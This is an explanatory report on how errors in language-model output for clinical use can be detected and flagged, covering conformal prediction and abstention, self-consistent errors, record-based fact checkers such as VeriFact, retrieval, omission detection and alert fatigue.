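*Conformal prediction* turns a score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical multiple-choice questions. The inputs are the probability the model gives each option and a *calibration set* of questions with known answers.

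Suppose the calibration set has 99 questions. For each one, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th as its cutoff, say 0.85. For a new question, it keeps every option that scores 0.85 or lower, which means the model gave that option a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the four options 55%, 25%, 17% and 3%, the set contains the first three. An easy question might leave only one option, so a larger set signals more uncertainty.

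If the new question is the same kind as the other 99, the score of its correct option is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though the sets will then be large.

This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. A hospital that calibrates on clinic patients and then uses the system in intensive care breaks the assumption, and a new version of the model might too. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of common problems and 60% of rare ones and still meet the target.

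Free text adds another difficulty because it has no fixed list of options. The software has to sample answers from the model, and the right one may never appear. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that the promised rate then can't exceed the share of calibration questions for which a correct answer was sampled. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) has the system abstain in such cases.

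Clinicians could easily misread the guarantee as applying to the answers they see. Suppose the sets contain the right option for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the system answers only the 500 questions whose set has a single option. All 100 sets that miss the right option could be among those 500, which would make 20% of the answers wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers the system gives.

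### From a score to abstention

A system can use any of these scores to decide when to abstain. It answers if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. If the score is a well-calibrated probability, the threshold can be based on how serious a mistake would be, as in the scoring rule that discourages guessing. A score that only ranks answers needs a threshold set on test cases.

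GPT-4o's results in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues show the trade-off. The model answered 89% of the exam questions correctly. At the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 98% of the answers above it and 66% of those below it were correct. These rates imply that a system withholding every answer below the threshold would withhold about 710 of the 2,522 answers, including about 240 of the 277 wrong ones. But it would also withhold about 470 right answers and let about 36 wrong ones through. The researchers chose the threshold on the same questions, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

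A developer can also let the model decide whether to answer. Machcha and colleagues added an option like "I don't know" to exam questions and used GPT-4.1-mini to remove key details from some of them. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of the altered questions they reviewed. The tested model was right to abstain in 71% of the cases where it did, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where it should have. These percentages could come from a sample as small as 49 questions, so they are rough. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less with "thinking mode" on.

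### Errors that the scores miss

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* when 15 new samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. In some datasets, according to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

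Several believable medical errors are probably of this kind. Removing randomness barely changed how often models went along with planted medical details, so repeated samples would often agree on the invented finding. An outdated guideline that appears many times in the training text could have the same effect. A model's internal activity may reveal some of these errors. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a maths question, while its hidden state still showed signs of uncertainty. This single example doesn't show how often the same thing happens in medicine.

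Omissions are a more basic problem, because the scores apply only to text the model has written. If a note leaves out the patient's chest pain, there is no low-probability token and no claim to turn into a question. Sampling the whole note several times might help if some versions mention the pain, but not if every version leaves it out. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a detector that scored only the written advice would have missed them.

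The better methods also need data that many commercial models don't provide. CEBaG needs token probabilities, and a probe normally needs the hidden states as well. Bentegeac and colleagues had to exclude Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither gave access to token probabilities, and Machcha and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models for the same reason. Hospitals that use such models can still ask the model how confident it is, or repeat a question and count matching answers.

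A second, open model could also read the finished text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains its classifiers on the hidden states of this second model, so the model that wrote the text can be closed. On a different set of general questions, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943, but the original threshold for flagging was no longer suitable.

### Tests that flatter detectors

When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tokens in a summary are unsupported, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 10% of the supported tokens. Its AUROC would be about 0.85 or higher. But it flags 16 unsupported tokens and 98 supported ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. Xiao and colleagues warn about this problem, and a version of their own method had an AUROC of 0.94 but an AUPRC of only 0.29 on the model-written summaries.

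A high AUPRC can be misleading when a model gets most questions wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* reports an AUPRC of 0.866 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 3B on the medical questions, but the model got 78% of them wrong, so flagging answers at random would have scored about 0.78.

Mixing easy and hard tasks in one test can also raise a detector's score. If a model makes many errors in one task and few in another, the detector gets credit for telling the tasks apart, even if it can't find the errors within either. In *Grounding Probes*, the classifier's AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when computed for each task and then averaged.

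The labels for right and wrong are also sometimes unreliable. Liang and colleagues note that researchers often don't make clear how they decided whether an answer was correct. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was at least 0.5. By that rule, "15 mg once a day" would count as correct when the reference answer was "15 mg once a week", because four of the five words match. A detector that flagged the daily dose as an error would be marked wrong.

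Small tests make it hard to say which method is best. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy came last of four detectors on one small model, with an AUROC of 0.691, and first on another, with 0.892. A simple comparison of word sequences did best on the first model. But the two models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly, so each AUROC depended on very few correct answers, and the methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped. A hospital would learn more by testing a detector on its own notes, with the model it plans to use and clinicians' judgements of what is wrong.

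## Checking statements against the patient record and the medical literature

A model that makes the same mistake every time gives little sign of uncertainty, so catching the mistake usually requires evidence from outside the model. An *external checker* compares each statement in the output with a reference, such as the patient's record, a clinical guideline or a drug database. It can catch such a mistake if the reference is right and the checker finds the relevant part of it.

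### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a discharge summary: "She stopped apixaban in May because of a stomach bleed, takes metoprolol 50 mg twice a day, and will see a cardiologist in two weeks." Apixaban is a blood thinner. A checker handles the sentence in four steps:

1. It splits the sentence into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. A language model usually does this.
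2. For each claim, it searches the record for relevant passages. A search by meaning can match "stomach bleed" with "GI haemorrhage", and a search by exact words is better for drug names and doses.
3. A language model reads the claim beside the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or don't address it.
4. The checker returns the verdict with the passage and its date, so that a clinician can look at the evidence.

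| Claim | Passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She stopped apixaban in May | Clinic note, 12 May: "Stopped apixaban, frequent nosebleeds" | Supported |
| She had a stomach bleed | Emergency note, 9 June: "GI haemorrhage, first episode" | Supported |
| She stopped apixaban because of the stomach bleed | Both notes | Contradicted |
| She takes metoprolol 50 mg twice a day | Medication list, 14 June: "Metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" | Contradicted |
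| She will see a cardiologist in two weeks | None | Not addressed |

The first step can easily omit the third claim. If it produced only "she stopped apixaban" and "she had a stomach bleed", the checker would approve both and miss the false explanation. The last claim may be fabricated, or the doctor may have booked the appointment by phone that morning. A claim marked "not addressed" should therefore prompt a question to the doctor rather than automatic deletion.

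The splitting step can also create errors. In one summary, a list of tests and findings turned into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't show. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others when splitting clinical notes. A tool's percentage of unsupported claims therefore depends partly on which model did the splitting.

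The judging step needs precise rules. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells the judge to treat certainty as part of the claim, so "she has pneumonia" contradicts a reference that only raises the possibility. The judge also may not use its own medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as not addressed.

Negative claims are hard to check because notes seldom list everything a patient doesn't have. *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, accepts a negative claim unless it finds evidence against it. It accepts a positive claim only if the text supports it and the claim passes a check for clinical plausibility. In a discharge summary, the rule for negative claims could approve "no signs of dehydration" when nobody had examined the patient for it, which is the error the African primary care study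 found.

### VeriFact

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind built at Stanford. The software splits the patient's record, too, into short facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts, each with its date, the type of note and the type of author. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, then gives a verdict and a reason. The "Not Supported" label covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that it supports only in part.

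In the paper's example, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact approved 27 of the summary's 30 claims. It rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. Like the apixaban claim, this one gave the wrong cause for a real event.

The main test used two summaries of each hospital stay for 100 intensive care patients, one written by a doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each of the 13,290 statements. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary containing 30 statements. The final version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from Gemma, Qwen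 and DeepSeek models.

On the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' majority verdict for up to 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a top figure of 93.2% from the published version of the study.

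Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks statements against the patient record better than the average clinician, but they measured VeriFact's agreement with the majority of clinicians and the clinicians' agreement with each other. The majority is easier to match because it filters out individual mistakes. If nearly all the disagreements were two against one, each clinician matched the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences, helped a little by their own vote counting toward it. By that measure, VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on claims.

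Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker catches errors, since most of the statements were true and a checker that approved everything would have scored well. For claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%. That figure was bound to be lower than overall agreement because it leaves out every claim the clinicians unanimously approved, but it still means the test had no firm standard for these claims, which matter most.

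VeriFact did worse on the summaries written by doctors, where agreement on individual claims was 79.2% even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts into one. These doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. A doctor who corrects a draft by adding what the patient said at the bedside could therefore get a warning about the correction.

The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. For values stored in tables, such as laboratory results, *DOSSIER* returns the actual rows that prove or disprove a claim. NYU Langone chose a simpler method after its pilot of hospital summaries. According to Becker's Hospital Review, every fact in a summary there now links to the original note, so clinicians don't have to search for the source but still have to check the fact against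 it themselves.

### Realistic errors for testing a checker

Researchers often test checkers on errors they have planted. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Med-HEAL* that planted errors may differ substantially from the ones models make when reading real records, so they collected natural ones. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answered 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries and got 348 (36.2%) wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with clinician-verified answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of three medical students 94% of the time.

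GPT-4o found factual errors in 98.0% of the wrong answers and incomplete reasoning in 82.2%, but wholly invented material in only 5.2%. Testing a checker only on made-up diseases and laboratory tests would therefore leave out most mistakes like these. BioMistral's accuracy fell from 74.1% when the question came with one discharge summary to 38.9% when it came with three. The drop may be partly due to its small context window of about 4,000 tokens, which a few long notes can fill.

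Liao and colleagues didn't compare checkers on planted and natural errors, so their warning is plausible but untested. They also chose BioMistral because it makes many mistakes, and its errors may differ from a 2026 model's errors as much as planted errors do.

One of their cases also shows how a judge can go wrong. BioMistral's answer gave a fall as the cause of a thigh fracture and described an operation to insert a nail, but the discharge summary listed a drug as the cause and recorded a hip replacement. GPT-4o rejected the answer, but based its reasoning on how surgeons typically treat such fractures, not on the record. A judge that reasons this way could approve a false statement whenever it describes the usual treatment.

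### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval-augmented generation searches for evidence before the model writes, rather than afterwards as a checker does, and can give the model facts newer than its training text. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a retrieval system called CORA on skin disease cases published after the models' training. On the 43.8% of questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of the weaker Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%.

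A search can return text on the right topic that doesn't answer the question. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined a typical retrieval-augmented system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. GPT-4o often cited the irrelevant passages, and the share of its answers that were factually correct fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it.

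Poor retrieval also led to omissions. When the search failed to find evidence for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The model apparently left out facts it could otherwise have supplied because the retrieved passages didn't mention them.

Rewriting the search query and filtering out irrelevant passages improved accuracy for all nine models tested, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. Retrieval may still work well in a carefully built product, as the clinical tools in NOHARM suggest.

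A model can have the right passage and still misread it. In an example from Med-HEAL, a patient's haemoglobin had risen from 9.0 to 11.6, and the model quoted both numbers correctly but concluded that the level had not improved. A search engine can't prevent this kind of error. Kim, Jeong and colleagues add that retrieval may help less when a model can't easily reconcile the passage with what it learned in training.

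A model can quote a source accurately and still fail to support its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

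Most of the claims that weren't fully supported by their quotations were partly supported. In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised a woman to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the twelfth week. When a judge model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, it found full support for enough of the remaining claims to raise the fully supported share to 85.1%. So Claude had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it.

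Less often, the model overstated the guideline. It might change "should" to "must", apply advice about people with diabetes to everyone, or present an association as a cause. These errors are more worrying than a missing detail because a reader who glances at the quotation will see nearly the same words as in the claim.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged that 60.6% of the sources CORA cited supported its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with at least one supporting source and on 65.8% of those with none. Checking the citations therefore helps find wrong answers, but about one in 14 answers with apparent support was still wrong, and physicians are more easily swayed by these wrong answers than by ones without apparent support.

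### When the reference is wrong

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Suppose that in July a doctor had mistakenly written "stopped apixaban due to GI bleed" in the invented patient's chart. The checker could then find support for the false explanation, and if colleagues had copied the line into four later notes, it would find five supporting passages that all came from one mistake. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. An unchecked AI summary in the record adds to the problem because the next checker may use it as evidence.

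One partial remedy is to compare different parts of the record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) checks clinical notes against the record's tables, which requires working out what period each statement refers to and which rows should match it. A mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is, since the note may contain a slip or a nurse may have entered the wrong value in the table.

Clinicians' notes are also an imperfect standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The comparison was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what the patient said. Still, a test that treats such notes as perfect will mark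 some correct statements as errors.

Guidelines go out of date. Zhang and colleagues' collection combines a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease with 2025 and 2026 guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol, which cover some of the same topics. A claim that matched the 2019 text would count as supported even if a later guideline had changed the advice. Current guidelines can also disagree. For example, a blood pressure of 135/85 counts as hypertension in the United States but not under the European cardiology guideline. A checker should therefore store each guideline's date and issuing body, remove replaced editions, and show both passages when current guidelines disagree.

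#### Drug databases as fixed rules

For some errors, a lookup is more dependable than a language model. A drug-interaction database lists dangerous combinations, usually with a severity grade. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim and methotrexate can severely damage the bone marrow when taken together. If a model suggests trimethoprim for a patient who takes methotrexate, the software finds the pair in its list and raises an alert. It does so every time, however confident the model was. A similar rule against daily methotrexate for arthritis would catch the dosing error that repeated sampling misses when all ten answers repeat it.

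The rules cover only the cases their developers included, and they depend on correct input. If a model misreads a brand name and records the wrong active ingredient, as happened in the tests on Indian prescriptions, the software will look up the wrong drug and may find nothing to report. It may also find nothing if a medicine is missing from the patient's list. Simple rules also ignore context, so they can raise alerts about combinations that a specialist has chosen deliberately.

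### Searching for omissions

To find omissions, a checker has to work out what the text should have contained and then look for each item, without a written claim to guide the search. Even a good summary leaves out most of the record, so the checker must also decide which facts matter. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models' ratings of how important each detail was barely agreed, with a *kappa* of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading rules, the *kappa* between two models from different companies was 0.66.

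#### A checklist from a physician

One solution is to have physicians list the facts to check. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must contain for each of 30 patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary included each fact. On one set of summaries, the vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. On another set, the vote and a single physician were about equal.

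GPT-4o included only 48% of the chosen facts when it wrote a summary from a single prompt, but 65% when it worked through the notes one at a time and then checked its draft. Omissions outnumbered contradictions in every system.

This method suits a hospital that wants to compare tools or monitor one over time. It doesn't suit checking every new summary, because someone has to read each case and choose the facts first. With only three facts per patient, many other omissions could go unnoticed. The physicians also chose those facts from the original discharge summary, which may itself have omitted things.

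Guidelines can supply part of the list for medical advice. If a drug requires a kidney test before the first dose, a rule can check for the test whenever the model recommends the drug. The rule works for any patient, but it won't reveal that a particular patient mentioned chest pain on the way out.

#### A checklist from a model

Fox and colleagues tested whether a model can find omissions without a physician's list. The lead author works for Composo, a company that runs automated checks of this kind. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each containing a note with a single known error and the same note without it. A judge model scored each note against the consultation transcript.

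The eight versions of the judge gave the note with the error the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not make it useful on single notes. Two of the designs showed the same weakness with a judge from the Gemini family, although one detected about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

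The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions the clindamycin allergy. The list has to be selective, because a simple version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the notes that had no error.

The better of two refined versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of those without. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an important omission, it would flag about 74 of them and about 50 of the other 800, so about 60% of its flags would be correct. It would leave about 126 notes with omissions unflagged. Performance on real notes could differ, since the researchers found that none of their thresholds carried over to notes from commercial scribes.

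Both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, a note might mention an examination finding in its conclusions but omit it from the examination section. In the study of draft replies to patients, physicians missed most errors but caught omissions about as often as other mistakes, so a human reviewer may help catch omissions that an automated checker misses.

### When a second model shares the first one's mistakes

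In most of these systems, the checker is itself a language model. VeriFact used the same Llama model to write the summaries, split them into claims and check those claims, and its verdicts still largely matched the clinicians'. A model that generated a false statement from memory may well label it as false when given the right passage, because comparing two texts is easier than recalling a fact. Without that passage, the checker is more likely to repeat the original error.

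Liao and colleagues had five small models review and correct their own answers, using the discharge summary and a worked example. Accuracy improved significantly for three of the five, and the largest gain was from 76.9% to 85.9%. BioMistral, the least accurate model, was also the worst at checking its answers. It gained little and often couldn't follow the instruction to find its own mistake.

Using other models to help check statements can improve the results, as NOHARM's tests of review also found. In Grolleau and colleagues' study, the vote of ten different models agreed with the physicians much better than any single model did. By contrast, in Fox and colleagues' tests, asking the same judge eight times added little.

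A checker can still miss errors made by a different writing model. Both models may have learned the same outdated guideline or read the same false entry in the record, and models from different companies all have difficulty with omissions. A model used as a judge may also rate text from its own developer's models too highly. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this when they repeated their evaluation with two other judges, although agreement between the judges was far from perfect. A hospital can measure directly how often its checker misses the writing model's errors by giving it real examples and counting how many it approves.

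## Deciding which doubts to show the clinician

A detector gives each statement a score, and someone has to choose the score at which to flag a statement. A low threshold catches more errors but also flags many correct statements, and clinicians who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking. The best threshold depends on how rare errors are, how much harm each could do and how much work it takes to check a statement.

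### How many flags are real

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements and 15 are wrong, close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found in visit notes. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct statements:

15 × 0.80 = 12 real flags, and 985 × 0.05 ≈ 49 false alarms.

That makes about 61 flags, with a positive predictive value of 12/61, or about 20%. Most of the flags are false alarms because correct statements outnumber wrong ones by 66 to 1. Checking only the 61 flagged statements at 20 seconds each would take about 20 minutes, instead of five and a half hours for all 1,000, but would miss three errors.

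A hospital could instead check only the statements where an error is most dangerous, such as doses and allergies. Suppose there are 100 of these:

| Statements checked | Wrong | Flags | Real flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 15 | 61 | 12 | 20% |
| 100 doses and allergies, same error rate | 1.5 | 6 | 1.2 | 20% |
| The same 100, if 5 are wrong | 5 | 9 | 4 | 46% |
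| The same 100, 5 wrong, with false alarms on 1% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 81% |

Checking fewer statements reduces the number of flags, but each flag is more likely to mark a real error only if errors are more common among the statements checked or the detector raises fewer false alarms on them. Doses plausibly produce fewer false alarms, because software can compare a number directly with the medication list. However, errors in the remaining statements go unchecked.

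Results from a real system fall in a similar range. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a flagging system on five types of medical summary. They set its threshold so that, on average, at most 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. With 99 labelled summaries, this would mean choosing the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while missing an unsupported one in at most 14 summaries. The system flagged 8–24% of sentences and caught 83–95% of the unsupported ones. Since 4.4–8.5% of sentences were unsupported, about 22–49% of the flags were correct, depending on the type of summary.

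In one example, the system flagged 6 of 33 sentences about a man with heart failure. Two were unsupported, including one saying that a nurse would come in to review his medications. The false alarms included advice to keep avoiding salty foods.

A limit on missed errors doesn't limit the number of flags. When Bedi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score the sentences, the system had to flag every sentence in both test sets to meet the same target. The system flagged about 14% of sentences when Llama 3.3 wrote the summaries, compared with 37–62% when Gemini 2.5 Pro or either of two GPT-5 models wrote them. A hospital that changes its model therefore needs to set the threshold again.

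Some false alarms come from defining errors too strictly. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a checker that flagged a diagnosis of acid reflux because the patient had mentioned only heartburn and regurgitation. It also flagged "alert, in no acute distress", a standard phrase for a patient who seems well. A second check that allowed reasonable inferences accepted most such statements, and the remaining flags mainly concerned invented medical history and unsupported medications. As a practical test, Fox and colleagues had one of their judge models check whether the note would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports.

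Agreement between several outputs can help rank flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited 606 flags on answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 284 (47%) were real errors and 235 (39%) were the checker's own mistakes. Most of the others came from differences between guidelines, and the rest from differences between editions. Items flagged in all four versions of the system were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one version and 23% for items flagged in two, so partial agreement was not a useful signal.

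### When a flag is worth a check

A flag is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of looking into it:

p × H × c > C

Here p is the probability that the statement is wrong, H is the harm if someone acts on it, c is the chance that checking catches the error, and C is the time the check takes. For convenience, we measure both H and C in units of one 20-second check, so C = 1.

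Suppose a summary gives a dose of methotrexate, and the detector estimates a 2% chance that the dose is wrong. Suppose also that acting on a wrong dose would be as bad as wasting 1,000 checks, and that looking at the prescription would reveal the error 90% of the time. The expected benefit of checking is then equivalent to avoiding 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18 wasted checks. This far outweighs the effort of one check, so the system should flag the dose.

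The same summary says that the patient is a retired teacher. The detector gives this detail a 20% probability of being wrong, but the harm is only 5, and the record mentions the patient's job clearly enough to check it only half the time. The expected benefit of flagging it is 0.20 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it should not be flagged, although it is ten times as likely to be wrong.

The harm an error could cause depends on the patient, so a hospital can't exclude every doubt about "social history". A former job matters a great deal if the patient has a lung disease that asbestos could have caused, and whether he lives with his daughter matters if the discharge plan relies on her help.

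The rule is a version of one that doctors have used since 1980 to decide on treatment. As Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, explain, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where the harm is that of treating someone without the disease and the benefit is that of treating someone with it. For a flag, the harm of a needless check is C and the net benefit of a useful one is H × c − C. The threshold is therefore C ÷ (H × c), which is 40% for the job and about 0.1% for the dose.

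If 1.5% of doses are wrong on average, a threshold of 0.1% would flag nearly every dose, and the reader couldn't tell which ones were doubtful. A better solution is to make doses easier to check. Software can compare every dose with the medication list and flag only mismatches, or the display can show the recorded dose instead of the model's version.

The numbers in the rule are hard to estimate. The value of p has to come from a calibrated score. For H, Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated severity weights, so they counted all errors equally. The value of c can be lower than expected. In a small study, three of the paper's authors reviewed 75 summaries, about half of them with flags. They edited 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags apparently didn't lead to more corrections.

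Telling a language model how much worse one error is than another and letting it choose may not work either. Liu and colleagues asked four open models, released in 2024, whether each of 768 patients was at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts said how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A model passed if its answers shifted towards "high" as missed cases were rated worse and towards "low" as false alarms were rated worse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. The two larger models passed with the original wording and failed with both paraphrases.

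Even when the prompt mentioned no costs, the models favoured catching diabetes over avoiding false alarms. They labelled 88–98% of the patients with diabetes as high risk, but also 51–72% of those without it. Newer models that reason before answering may do better, but a hospital can avoid the problem by having the model estimate the probability and using ordinary software to apply the threshold.

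### Alert fatigue in electronic records

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of clinicians to respond less to alerts as they receive more of them, especially irrelevant ones. Most of the evidence comes from warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

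An *override* usually means that the clinician kept the order despite the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* also counted cases in which the doctor cancelled the order but entered the same one again within 48 hours. Neither definition shows whether the clinician read the alert or was wrong to reject it. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%, so an override rate is weak evidence about safety unless someone also reviews the cases.

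Clinicians can have good reasons to override an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert recommending blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often because they wanted to recheck the patient's blood pressure or talk to the patient first.

Reducing false alarms doesn't stop clinicians from overriding important warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at Boston practices that had already cut unimportant warnings from their list. Clinicians still overrode 60% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the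 clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%).

Whether clinicians accept alerts seems to depend more on how many they receive than on how long they have been receiving them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a care reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, and clinicians with more patients didn't accept fewer reminders.

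If the 30% drop is causal, adding reminders eventually reduces the number that clinicians act on. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of reminders when there is one per visit. They would then act on 0.30 reminders per visit with one, 0.42 with two, 0.44 with three and 0.41 with four. This calculation is only an illustration, because the study compared clinicians rather than changing how many reminders they got. But it shows why the decision to show a flag should take into account the attention it draws away from other flags.

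#### How far this applies to generated text

Clinicians might be more willing to respond to flags on generated text than to drug alerts. Responding to a drug alert usually means reconsidering their own decision, but they may have no stake in a draft written by a model. Many drug alerts are also accurate but irrelevant to the patient, whereas a flag on text can lead to a correction whenever the flagged statement is wrong.

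On the other hand, a highlighted sentence is easier to ignore than a pop-up. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more often to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. A hospital may not notice that clinicians are ignoring highlights, since this leaves no override in the log.

Checking a flag also takes longer than dismissing an alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. A clinician could hardly find a passage in a record and compare it with a claim in that time.

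The findings about volume and repetition probably apply to text. Bedi and colleagues' system also marks passages in the record that a summary seems to have omitted. In one set of hospital records, about 19% of the marked sentences repeated something already marked, because clinicians had copied text from note to note. Showing each repeated passage only once would save effort without hiding any new information.

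### Flagging, blocking, abstaining and referring

A flag leaves the text unchanged and lets the reader decide what to do, which suits errors that the reader can check quickly. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting medical hallucinations, grades the evidence for each flag. The paper proposes showing the flags with the strongest evidence immediately and saving weaker ones for a later review. It also suggests accepting more false alarms for drug doses than for general document review, in line with the rule above.

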